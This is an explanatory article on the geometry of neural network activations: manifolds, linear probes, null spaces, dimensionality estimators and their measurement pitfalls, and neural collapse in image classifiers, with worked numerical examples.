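# The geometry of neural network representations and what it says about behaviour

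## What does it mean for a network's representations to have a geometry?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of steps called layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. Researchers who study representational geometry treat each list as the coordinates of a point in a space and describe the shape formed by the points from many inputs. They measure how far apart the points lie, how many directions they spread in, and whether they follow a curve. They study image classifiers, language models and other networks this way because they hope the shape will explain what a network does or predict where it will fail. They need to test whether it does, because a network can also contain structure that has no effect on its output.

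### From an input to a point

When Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, processes a sentence, it splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a list of 4,096 numbers for every token. This list is called an activation. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), for example, uses the last token's activations at layer 19. Each activation is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, called the layer's activation space. A layer's representation is all the activations it produces for a collection of inputs, along with the information they carry.

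Nobody can picture 4,096 dimensions, but the same vocabulary works in two. Imagine a layer that computes only two numbers, and four photographs that pass through it:

| Photograph | Activation | First minus second | First plus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat indoors | (3, 1) | 2 | 4 |
| Cat outdoors | (4, 2) | 2 | 6 |
| Dog indoors | (1, 3) | −2 | 4 |
| Dog outdoors | (2, 4) | −2 | 6 |

Distance is measured in a straight line. The two cats are 1.4 apart, and the indoor cat and indoor dog are 2.8 apart. The angle between two activations is the angle between the arrows drawn to them from the origin. It is 8 degrees for the two cats and 53 degrees for the indoor cat and indoor dog. A direction is a way of moving, regardless of how far. Going from dog to cat means adding (2, −2) whether the animals are indoors or outdoors, and going from indoors to outdoors means adding (1, 1) for either animal,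 so each distinction has its own direction. A subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin, contains every point that can be reached from the origin by combining some chosen directions.

Covariance describes the spread of the whole cloud with a table of how much each coordinate varies across the inputs and how much each pair varies together. It can be pictured as the ellipsoid that best fits the points. The table's eigenvectors are the ellipsoid's axes, and its eigenvalues are the variances along them. For the four photographs, the long axis runs along the cat–dog direction, with a variance of 2, and the short axis runs along the indoor–outdoor direction, with a variance of 0.5. The cat–dog direction therefore carries 80% of the total variance. Effective rank is computed from these eigenvalues and measures how many directions carry the variance.

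### Data manifolds and activation manifolds

An ellipsoid can't represent bends in the data. Points spread evenly around a ring have the same covariance as a round blob, even though a single number, the position along the ring, is enough to locate each of them. The ring is an example of a manifold, a shape that looks flat from close up, such as a curve (one dimension) or a curved sheet (two). A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to say where a point lies on it.

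The manifold hypothesis holds that real data with very many coordinates lie near a low-dimensional manifold. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) cites the example of three-by-three-pixel image patches, which are points in nine dimensions but fall close to a Klein bottle, a closed, one-sided, two-dimensional surface. The argument for whole photographs is looser. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) acknowledges that the hypothesis is controversial and repeats two reasons for it: a slight change of brightness or contrast turns one natural image into another, and pixels drawn at random almost never make a picture.

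A single smooth manifold is probably too simple a description. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) estimated the intrinsic dimension of each class in image datasets and found that it varied widely between classes in all but one dataset, which fits several separate manifolds better than one. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) ran a statistical test on the vectors that language models assign to tokens before using any context, and rejected the manifold hypothesis at many tokens in Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and other models. It is safest to treat "manifold" as an approximate name for the region where points concentrate.

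That region exists in both input space and activation space. The data manifold is the part of input space where real inputs fall, and the activation manifold is the part of activation space that the network's unaltered activations occupy. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) makes the relation precise by splitting a network at the layer of interest. A function φ maps the input to that layer's activations, and a second function ζ maps those activations to the output. The activation manifold is what φ produces from the data manifold, after any stretching, folding and squashing by the early layers. Training fits ζ only to activations that φ has produced from training data, so what ζ does with other points is an accidental result of the learned weights.

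For example, in *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, researchers trained a model to predict the next frame of a simulation in which a car rolls about in a valley. The activations for different car positions form something like a piece of string, with neighbouring positions next to each other. Position along the track is a single number, and its activation manifold is this curve. Such curves are harder to find in a language model, so researchers have to fit them. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) averages the activations for all prompts with the same right answer (such as Wednesday) and draws a smooth curve through the averages.

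"Off-manifold" is therefore ambiguous unless the manifold is named. A picture of random pixels is off the data manifold. An activation that an experimenter edits mid-run can be off the activation manifold even though the input was an ordinary photograph. Neither is the same as being out-of-distribution, which means being unlike the training data (in-distribution means being like it). For a classifier trained on clear pictures of cats and dogs, real photographs can be out-of-distribution because the class is new, as with a zebra, or because the image conditions are new, as with a cat in fog.

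### Measuring behaviour, and reading a representation

Geometry can only explain behaviour if behaviour is measurable too. A classifier gives a probability for each class. A language model gives a next-token distribution, a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write it as

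$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\big),$$

where λ(x) is the last activation for the text x and γ(y) is a fixed vector belonging to the token y. The product in the brackets is the token's logit, its score before the scores become probabilities. The vectors γ(y), stacked up, form a matrix called the unembedding. If a change to an activation changes this distribution, it has changed behaviour; otherwise it has not, at least for that token.

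A linear probe tests what information is easy to read from a network's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method. Researchers freeze the network and train a linear classifier to predict a label from the activations of one layer. The paper compares the probe to a thermometer because it measures the network without altering it. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, probes for the object class had an error of 99% on the raw pixels and 31% at the last block, and the error fell at almost every step between. Each layer computes only from what came before, so no layer can add information about the photograph, but the object class becomes easier to read with depth.

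The success of such simple readouts led to the linear representation hypothesis, that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space and the concept's strength as how far an activation extends along that direction. The idea goes back at least to work on word vectors in 2013, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) made it popular in its present form. The paper describes an activation as a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by its strength. The four photographs fit this description exactly, because every activation is (2.5, 2.5), plus or minus (1, −1) for the animal, plus or minus (0.5, 0.5) for the setting.

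Some researchers state the hypothesis more strongly than others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Known counterexamples, such as days of the week arranged in a circle, refute the strong version, while the weak one is so loose that hardly any finding could count against it. How well a linear probe works also depends on which concept it is trained to detect. In a model trained on moves of the board game Othello, linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy when classifying discs as black or white, but 99% when classifying them as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent.

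### Why the shape could matter, and why it might not

The argument that geometry matters starts from how layers connect. A layer typically multiplies the incoming activation by a matrix of weights before doing anything nonlinear. If a concept is a direction, as Elhage and colleagues point out, a single neuron in the next layer can pick it out in one step. For example, a neuron with weights (1, −1) outputs 2, 2, −2 and −2 for the four photographs, so a threshold at zero separates cats from dogs.

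If we swap the labels on the two outdoor pictures, the cats sit at (3, 1) and (2, 4) and the dogs at (4, 2) and (1, 3). The points and their covariance stay the same, and each activation still determines the animal. But the two cats' activations now add up to (5, 5), and so do the two dogs', so for any choice of weights the cats' outputs have the same total as the dogs'. This means no threshold can have both cats' outputs above it and both dogs' below it. The network would need another layer to separate the cats from the dogs.

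Some experimental evidence supports the idea that linear readers produce linear structure. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer (the architecture behind most language models) to do division modulo 97, but replaced its usual linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. With some random seeds, an orderly circular arrangement emerged anyway, and the probe worked in exactly those runs. The result shows that a nonlinear reader can remove the need for linear structure, but it comes from one arithmetic task in a two-layer network, so it doesn't show how often this happens in large models.

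A concept can be stored as a direction without being readable by a linear decoder (a matrix), and making it readable that way takes more dimensions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that if any k concepts out of a large stock can be active at once, the number of dimensions needed to store them as directions grows roughly in proportion to k when the decoder may be nonlinear, and almost as k² when it must be linear.

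The opposing argument uses the same matrix. The weights (1, −1) give zero for any step along (1, 1), so these steps are in the matrix's null space, the set of all steps it sends to zero. Moving the indoor cat by (10, 10), to (13, 11), leaves the output at 2, even though the step is five times as long as the distance between the indoor cat and the indoor dog. Moving it by (−1.5, 1.5) instead, about a seventh as far, changes the output to −1, which means dog. A probe that adds the two numbers and checks whether the total exceeds 5 tells indoors from outdoors without error, although this neuron's output carries no information about the setting.

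Real networks have such null spaces. In a transformer, the wide hidden layer of each feed-forward block affects the rest of the model only through a matrix that maps it to a narrower space. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an edit confined to that matrix's null space leaves the prediction unchanged. In practice, probes can also rely on information that the model doesn't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into many components and deleted some of them. Deleting components that only the probe used changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour, while deleting components that both used flipped the model's output far more often.

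A direction that a matrix almost ignores can still affect the output. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that the unembedding of GPT-2 Small nearly wipes out about a dozen of its 768 input directions, and that certain neurons write almost entirely into these directions. The neurons still affect the output because a normalisation step just before the unembedding rescales the whole activation. Adding length in these directions shrinks everything else, which makes the model less confident but seldom changes its top choice. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, held that rescaling fixed and changed the last activation of ten models along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. The logits moved less than under random changes of equal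 length, but the predicted distribution changed several times as much on average. When "cup" and "glass" are nearly tied, a tiny difference between their logits decides which one ranks higher. The null-space argument is therefore safe only for directions that everything downstream sends to zero.

Distances between activations can also change without affecting the network's outputs. If we double the first number in all four activations and halve the first weight, the outputs are still 2, 2, −2 and −2, but the indoor cat and the indoor dog are now 4.5 apart instead of 2.8. Park and colleagues prove more generally that, in the last layer of a language model, one can apply any invertible matrix to the activations and undo it in the token vectors without changing any probability. Training depends only on those probabilities, so it does not determine a unique set of distances and angles. Such a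 transformation preserves linear separability but can change distances, angles and the eigenvalues of the covariance.

### Collapse, and leaving the manifold

Attempts to connect shape with behaviour mostly rely on two properties. One is collapse versus richness, or how many distinctions a representation keeps. If both cats moved to one point and both dogs to another, the layer would still separate the animals perfectly but would no longer distinguish their settings. Image classifiers come close to this state, known as neural collapse, late in training. In dimensional collapse, which is milder, the points stay distinct but spread in far fewer directions than the layer allows. Model collapse is unrelated to both. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) defines it as the decline of generative models over successive rounds of training on AI-generated data, and warns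 against confusing it with neural collapse.

The other property is whether a point lies on or off the manifold. Moving the indoor cat's activation six steps along (1, −1) takes it to (9, −5). This is the right direction for "cat", but the neuron's output is now 14, whereas real photographs gave 2 or −2. The later layers have never received such a value. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathways" for parts of a network that natural activations leave inactive but such an edit can switch on. Steering, which means changing activations during a run to change the output, always carries this risk. In Goodfire's model of the car, moving an activation along the string made the predicted car roll smoothly over the hill, while moving it in a straight line between two points on the string took it through regions where the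 picture became garbled.

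## How is the geometry measured, and where do the measurements mislead?

To say that a representation has collapsed, researchers have to summarize its activations as a number. Most of the measures they use count dimensions, but they do so in different ways and can differ by a factor of ten or more on the same activations. Some well-known results also follow from arithmetic and would hold for almost any set of points.

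### Counting directions with eigenvalues

The simplest counts start from the eigenvalues of the covariance, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and divide each by their sum to get its share of the variance, pᵢ. The participation ratio and RankMe (the usual form of effective rank) are then

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}, \qquad \text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

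The sum in the second formula, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares, which is largest when they are all equal. If D directions carry equal variance and the others carry none, both formulas give exactly D. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that one extra direction with a tiny variance raises the ordinary rank of the matrix by one but hardly changes the participation ratio.

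Suppose four directions have shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The squares add up to 0.344, so the participation ratio is about 2.9. The entropy is 1.21, so RankMe is about 3.4. The rank is 4.

The participation ratio squares each direction's share of the variance, which gives small shares very little weight, so it never exceeds RankMe and can fall far below it. If one direction carries half the variance and a thousand others split the rest evenly, the participation ratio is 4, RankMe is 63 and the rank is 1,001. Two papers could correctly report dimensions of 4 and 63 for the same activations.

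A third summary describes how fast the eigenvalues fall. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found that the eigenvalues of language-model activations roughly follow a power law,

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}.$$

If the decay exponent α is 1, the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and if α is 2, it is a hundredth. A larger exponent means fewer directions dominate. The four shares above are close to α = 1, although an exact fit would make the third 0.167 instead of 0.125. Unlike RankMe, the exponent does not grow with the width of the layer, which helps when comparing models of different sizes. However, the exponent is meaningful only if the eigenvalues follow a power law.

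### Counting coordinates with nearest neighbours

All of these numbers describe an ellipsoid, so they can't register a bend. Estimating intrinsic dimension takes a local method, and the most popular is the two-nearest-neighbour estimator, or TwoNN. For every point x, one measures the distance T₁(x) to its nearest neighbour and T₂(x) to its second nearest. The estimate is

$$\hat d = \left[\ \text{average over } x \text{ of } \ln\frac{T_2(x)}{T_1(x)}\ \right]^{-1}.$$

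The formula works because the number of points within a distance r grows as r^d when points fill d dimensions evenly. Given the second neighbour's distance T₂, the first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius T₂, so the chance that it lies within r is (r/T₂)^d. The logarithm of the ratio of the second neighbour's distance to the first's therefore averages 1/d. The second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first on a line, 1.41 times as far on a plane, 1.07 times in ten dimensions and 1.007 times in a hundred.

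Intrinsic dimension can differ from effective rank even for points scattered at random around a circle. Close up, the circle is nearly a straight line, so the distance ratios match those on a line and TwoNN gives about 1. The covariance of the same points has two equal eigenvalues, so the participation ratio and RankMe are both 2. A curve that winds through a hundred directions could have a participation ratio near 100 but an intrinsic dimension of 1.

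Neither count shows the hole in the middle. *Hidden Holes* (Fitz, Romero and Schneider, 2026) proposes a separate measure for holes, called perforation, and finds more such structure in recurrent language models than in GPT-style ones.

An early finding about trained networks was that their representations have low intrinsic dimension. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (Gong, Boddeti and Jain, 2018) estimated a dimension of 16 for a face-recognition network and 19 for an image classifier, although both used 512 numbers per image. A second network, trained to compress the activations to those sizes, kept much of the information but not all of it. The classifier's accuracy on a 100-class task fell from 83.4% to 77.0%. At a fixed rate of false matches, the share of genuine pairs that the face network recognised fell from 71% to 60%.

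Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated the intrinsic dimension in each layer of image classifiers. It was orders of magnitude below the number of units, rose in the early layers and then fell steadily towards the output. Across networks, its value in the last hidden layer predicted accuracy on test images. The pattern did not appear in untrained networks, in networks trained on random labels or in estimates based on principal components (the axes of the ellipsoid). Ansuini and colleagues concluded that networks that generalise represent their data on curved, low-dimensional manifolds.

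The rise in the early layers cannot be a rise in true dimension. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proves this for any layer that is Lipschitz, meaning that it stretches distances by at most some fixed factor L. Nearly all standard layers are Lipschitz. Such a layer maps every point within distance r of an input point to within Lr of the corresponding output point, so the ball of radius Lr around the output contains at least as much of the data as the ball of radius r around the input. If the amount of data near the input point shrinks like r^d as r goes to zero, the amount near the output point can't shrink any faster, so the dimension there is at most d.

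The same argument covers data on several separate manifolds, and looking at each class separately doesn't remove the contradiction, because the estimates for single classes also rise in ResNet-34, an image classifier. Estimates rise in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B too. Researchers already knew that these estimators run low in high dimensions, so they treated the results as lower bounds whose changes across layers were still meaningful. The theorem undermines that reading, because an error that stayed consistent from layer to layer could not make a flat or falling dimension appear to rise. The estimates still correlate with test accuracy, but the correlation is with some property of neighbour distances other than dimension.

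Stretching is one cause of false rises in measured dimension. The theorem concerns distances shrinking to zero, but real samples have gaps between points. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives the example of a manifold with one coordinate multiplied by a large factor. Neighbours then differ almost only along that coordinate, so the measured dimension is 1 regardless of the true dimension. If a later layer shrinks the coordinate back to its original scale, the estimate rises even though the manifold's dimension has not changed.

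Noise pushes the estimate up for a different reason, because it scatters points in every direction at very short range. When Chun and colleagues tested TwoNN on synthetic data of known dimension with moderate noise, its estimate was far too high. The estimator can thus err in either direction, and nobody knows the true dimension of real activations to check it against.

The theorem places no such limit on effective rank, because a layer can bend a line into a ring, which raises the participation ratio from 1 to 2. Chun and colleagues found that the participation ratio in a Llama 3 model rose towards the middle layers and then fell, and the theorem doesn't rule out that the rise is real.

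### One word for several quantities

Starting in the early 2000s, neuroscientists recorded dozens to hundreds of neurons at once in places such as the locust's olfactory system and the primate premotor cortex. They found that a few components explained most of the activity, and called it low-dimensional. Jazayeri and Ostojic, in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, observe that neuroscience studies, too, have since defined dimensionality in different ways. Embedding dimensionality is the number of directions the activity occupies, and corresponds to effective rank.

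In *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?* (The Transmitter, 2026), the neuroscientist Matthew Perich warns that the field may go wrong if it relies on one interpretation of dimensionality or treats dimensionality as the final measure of what a circuit computes. The article illustrates the ambiguity with an origami crane, which can usefully be described as a two-dimensional sheet of paper or as a shape folded in three-dimensional space.

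Researchers also disagree about what a low estimate of dimensionality would show. In *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, Humphries separates a weak principle, that reducing dimensions is a convenient way to make sense of recordings, from a strong one, that it brings us closer to how circuits compute. Experimenters can test the difference in an artificial network by deleting directions and seeing what happens.

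Li and colleagues tested how much high-variance directions matter in six language models from the Pythia and OLMo-2 families, which answered between 84% and 97% of a set of multiple-choice science questions correctly. Removing the ten directions with the most variance changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most. Keeping only those ten reduced accuracy to between 16% and 23%, no better than guessing among four options, and keeping only the top fifty gave about 32%. A summary that kept most of the variance would therefore have discarded what these models needed for the task. The result comes from a single benchmark, but because it comes from an intervention, it is evidence against treating a direction's variance as a measure of its importance.

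### Measuring only what a classifier has to separate

One response is to build the task into the measurement. Scores for neural collapse do this by comparing the spread within classes to the spread between them. A more elaborate framework, GLUE (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency), measures how easily a linear classifier could separate the classes. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) use it in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* to predict how well an image classifier's features will work for new classes.

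In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, a linear boundary can usually separate two classes of training images, so testing for separability doesn't distinguish good representations from mediocre ones. GLUE makes the test harder by treating each class as a solid shape, the convex hull of its activations, and projecting all the shapes onto random subspaces with fewer dimensions. The critical number of neurons, N_crit, is the smallest number of dimensions at which the classes remain linearly separable in at least half of these projections. Well-separated classes remain separable in fewer dimensions, so a lower N_crit is better.

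For K classes, N_crit breaks down as

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{K \, D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,\big(1 + R_{\text{eff}}^{-2}\big)}.$$

All three quantities on the right come from anchor points, the points on each class's shape that most affect where the boundary goes. They resemble the support vectors of a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on the hardest examples. But GLUE averages over many random projections instead of looking for the single best boundary.

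The effective dimension, D_eff, measures how many directions the anchor points vary in. It is lower when different classes vary along similar directions. The effective radius, R_eff, is the size of that variation relative to the distance of the class centres from the origin. It also falls when the centres move apart. For uncorrelated random spheres, the two measures reduce to the spheres' own dimension and radius.

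The effective utility, Ψ_eff, runs from 0 to 1. It drops when a network reduces the variation within each class without making the classes easier to separate, and it goes to zero if every class shrinks to a point.

For two classes with an effective dimension of 10, a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.9, the formula gives an N_crit of about 11. Halving the dimension lowers it to 5.6, and halving the radius instead lowers it to 4.4. The ImageNet classifiers that Chou and colleagues list have dimensions between about 6 and 13 and utilities between 0.89 and 0.96.

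The formula is true by construction. Chou and colleagues define the three quantities using three averages, a, b and c, taken over anchor points, where a is N_crit itself. The dimension is b/K, the utility is c/a and the bracket containing the radius is b/c, so both sides of the formula reduce to a. The formula divides N_crit into parts with a geometric meaning, but the fact that it holds in a trained network is not evidence about that network. The parts provide evidence only if they predict something else. Their values also depend on choices made beforehand. Chou and colleagues sample 50 points per class, analyse classes in pairs and first transform the data to make sure the pairs are separable.

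### Too few inputs, or one large coordinate

A participation ratio computed from a small sample is too low. The extreme case is easy to see: after centring, 50 activations can't occupy more than 49 directions, however many the layer uses. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the general case. With n inputs, q recorded neurons and a true participation ratio γ, the usual calculation gives on average

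$$\frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

The term for neurons matters for brain recordings, which include only a few of the cells in a region. In an artificial network one can read every neuron, so only the number of inputs is a problem. If the true value is 100, then 50 inputs give about 33 and 500 inputs give about 83. Using the same number of inputs for every network makes comparisons fairer but still not accurate. With 50 inputs, a network whose true value is 200 measures 40, compared with 33 for a network whose true value is 100, so a twofold difference appears as a difference of about 20%.

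The bias arises because the usual formula averages products of activations in which the same input sometimes appears twice. Chun and colleagues correct it by averaging only over products in which all the inputs (and, where necessary, all the neurons) differ. They tested this on a Llama 3 model with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. When they used only a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate was much too low at every layer, although it still rose and fell across the layers in roughly the same pattern. The corrected estimate hardly depended on the number of sentences.

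Using more inputs doesn't help when one coordinate is much larger than the rest. Suppose ten independent coordinates each have a variance of 1, so the participation ratio and RankMe are both 10. Multiplying one coordinate by ten raises its variance to 100, which lowers the participation ratio to 1.2 and RankMe to 1.6. Both measures now indicate that the representation has collapsed, yet the next layer can undo the change by dividing one weight by ten. Standardising the coordinates before measuring removes this problem, but gives equal weight to coordinates that may contain only noise. It helps to compute each measure with and without standardising, and again with the few largest directions left out.

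### Figures that any cloud would give

Late in training, the average activations of an image classifier's classes tend to point as far apart from one another as possible. For K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of these averages, measured from their common centre, is then −1/(K−1). *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) shows that averaging the cosines over all pairs and checking whether the result is near −1/(K−1) cannot establish whether the classes are arranged this way.

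The proof takes a few lines. Let v₁, …, v_K be the class averages after subtracting their mean, so that they add up to zero. The squared length of their sum is then also zero, and expanding it gives

$$0 = \Big\|\sum_k v_k\Big\|^2 = \sum_k \|v_k\|^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} \langle v_j, v_k\rangle.$$

If every vector has the same length r, the first sum is Kr². The second has K(K−1) terms, each equal to r² times a cosine, so it equals K(K−1)r² times the mean cosine. The two sums add to zero, and dividing by Kr² gives 0 = 1 + (K−1) × (mean cosine), so the mean cosine is −1/(K−1) whatever directions the vectors point in.

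Three arrangements of four unit vectors show how little the average reveals:

| Arrangement | Cosines of the six pairs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners of a regular tetrahedron | −1/3 six times | −1/3 | 0 |
| North, south, east, west | −1 twice, 0 four times | −1/3 | 0.47 |
| Two north, two south | 1 twice, −1 four times | −1/3 | 0.94 |

Only the tetrahedron has the arrangement in question, and in the last case two pairs of classes coincide. A test should use the spread of the cosines, which differs among the three. Abrahao himself relied on the mean in an earlier version of his paper. He grouped a language model's tokens into ten categories, found a mean cosine of about −0.10 against an ideal of −0.111, and interpreted this as learned structure. Random groupings of the same tokens have mean cosines as close to the ideal or closer.

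A second result from that earlier version became smaller but did not disappear. For each token, Abrahao averaged the activations from which the model had to predict it, then grouped these averages with k-means, which assigns each point to the group with the nearest centre. The groups were hundreds of times tighter, relative to the distances between them, than groups with shuffled labels. This looked like overwhelming evidence that the model had formed categories.

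But k-means will cut any elongated cloud into compact groups, and shuffling the labels always destroys that compactness. So Abrahao repeated the procedure on random Gaussian clouds that had the same covariance as the real data but no linguistic content. With the full vocabulary, the real activations gave ratios between 703 and 865, while the random clouds gave ratios between 458 and 769. Overall, the random clouds reproduced the earlier separations to within a factor of 1.1 to 1.75.

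This control is deliberately strict. If a model forms categories, they add variance along the directions that separate them, and the random cloud inherits that variance. The remaining factor is therefore a lower bound on the learned structure. The random clouds show that the original claim was too large, but they don't rule out categories. Other controls suggest that some category structure is learned, since untrained models show about a tenth as much of it as trained ones.

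A score's units can also create a trend. The same earlier version reported that a score for the tightness of categories improved 145-fold from the smallest Pythia model to the largest. The score had units of one over distance squared, and activations have 512 coordinates in the smallest model and 4,096 in the largest. The square of the ratio between them is 64, which accounts for most of the improvement. With a unitless score, the trend was flat or slightly reversed.

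The last of these errors came from how missing distances were filled in, not from the formula. Abrahao had built a detector for unfamiliar documents from the distances between activations and category centres, and it scored between 0.91 and 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But only about 500 frequent tokens had a distance, and every other token received a fixed substitute value. The scores were high because unfamiliar documents contained more of these other tokens. When he scored only the tokens that had real distances, the detector fell to between 0.36 and 0.45, worse than guessing.

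## Why do image classifiers collapse each class to a point, and does that make them generalise?

An image classifier usually stops making mistakes on its training images long before training ends. Its loss keeps falling after that because its correct predictions can still become more confident. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) measured the last hidden layer during this late phase. They trained three kinds of classifier (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven standard datasets, from the handwritten digits of MNIST to the photographs of ImageNet, and found the activations moving towards the same symmetrical arrangement. They called this neural collapse. Test accuracy usually kept rising while the arrangement formed, which suggested that neural collapse might help explain generalisation, meaning accuracy on new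 images of the same kind.

### Four properties of a collapsed layer

Neural collapse consists of four properties, which researchers number NC1 to NC4:

1. The variance within each class vanishes. Every training image of a cat ends up with almost the same activation, the mean for cats.
2. The class means form a simplex frame. Measured from their common centre, they all have the same length, and every pair makes the same angle, which is as wide as possible.
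3. The classifier's weights align with the means. The last layer has one weight vector per class, which comes to point the same way as that class's mean.
4. Decisions become nearest-mean. The network picks the class whose mean lies closest to the activation.

The fourth property follows from the second and third if the classes have equal biases. The squared distance from an activation h to a class mean m is ‖h‖² − 2h·m + ‖m‖². When all the means have the same length, the nearest mean is the one with the largest dot product h·m. If the weights are the means times a common factor, the class with the nearest mean also has the highest logit.

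Papyan and colleagues scored the first property with

$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{K}\,\operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

where K is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of the activations around their own class means, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around their centre. The dagger marks a pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix along the directions where it is not zero and ignores the rest. The score therefore measures the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, and it approaches zero as the classes tighten.

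Some later papers, including *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (Rupa, 2026), use a simpler ratio, Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B), which can disagree with the original formula. For the four photographs of cats and dogs in the first section, the simpler ratio is 0.5/2, or 0.25. The original formula gives zero because the cats differ from each other only along (1, 1), while the class means differ only along (1, −1). A zero on the original formula therefore rules out spread along the directions that separate the classes, but not in other directions.

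### The widest even spacing

For three classes, the simplex frame is an equilateral triangle. The means can sit at (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), and the dot product of any two is −1/2, the cosine of 120 degrees. For four classes, it is a regular tetrahedron, with means at (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Each mean has a squared length of 3 and any two have a dot product of −1, so the cosine is −1/3 and the angle is about 109 degrees. For K classes, the cosine is −1/(K−1), so the angle shrinks as the number of classes grows and is about 96 degrees for ten classes.

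No arrangement has a wider angle between its closest pair than a simplex does. The squared length of the sum of K vectors of length 1 equals K plus the sum of the cosines over all K(K−1) ordered pairs. It can't be negative, so the cosines average at least −1/(K−1), the value for every pair in a simplex. The closest pair has the largest cosine, which can't be below the average, so that pair is at least as close as the pairs in a simplex. An arrangement can only match the simplex if all its cosines are equal. Centred means of equal length have this average automatically, so training only has to make the cosines equal. Papyan and colleagues also proved that the simplex is an optimal code, meaning that if random noise disturbs class means of limited length, no other arrangement makes errors rarer in the limit of small noise.

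### Why variation inside a class only costs

Theorists explain collapse with the unconstrained features model. It assumes that the early layers are flexible enough to place each training image anywhere in the last hidden layer, so one can forget the images and optimise the activations directly. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy plus weight decay, a penalty on size:

$$\sum_{c,i}\log\Big(1+\sum_{c'\neq c}e^{(w_{c'}-w_c)^\top h_{ic}}\Big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(\sum_c\|w_c\|^2+\sum_{c,i}\|h_{ic}\|^2\Big).$$

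Here h_ic is the activation of image i in class c, w_c is the weight vector of that class, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

If the activations of one class differ, moving them all to their average lowers the loss. With the weights fixed, the cross-entropy is a convex function of the activation, so its value at the average of several points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. The first term therefore does not rise. The second term falls because the average squared length of a set of points equals the squared length of their mean plus their variance, and the move removes the variance. For example, the two cats at (3, 1) and (4, 2) have squared lengths of 10 and 20, which average 15. Their mean, (3.5, 1.5), has a squared length of 14.5, and the difference of 0.5 is their variance.

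The other properties also follow from keeping the penalty small. The dot product of two vectors of given lengths is largest when they point in the same direction, so aligning each class's weights with its mean produces the most confident predictions for the smallest penalty. When every class has the same number of images, there is no reason to separate one pair of classes more than another, so the class means are evenly spaced. Rupa lists proofs that the full collapsed arrangement is the unique optimum of this model for cross-entropy and for squared error.

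Weight decay may not be essential for classifiers. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025) proved in *Diagonalizing the Softmax* that training this model on cross-entropy alone also leads to neural collapse, at least from a special family of starting points. They also found that progress slows exponentially as the logits grow. Training can stall in practice too. Rupa trained small networks that classified every training image correctly from the tenth epoch (pass through the data), yet the simple ratio was still above 0.076 after 600 epochs of cross-entropy. Rupa had to switch to squared error to get it below 0.01.

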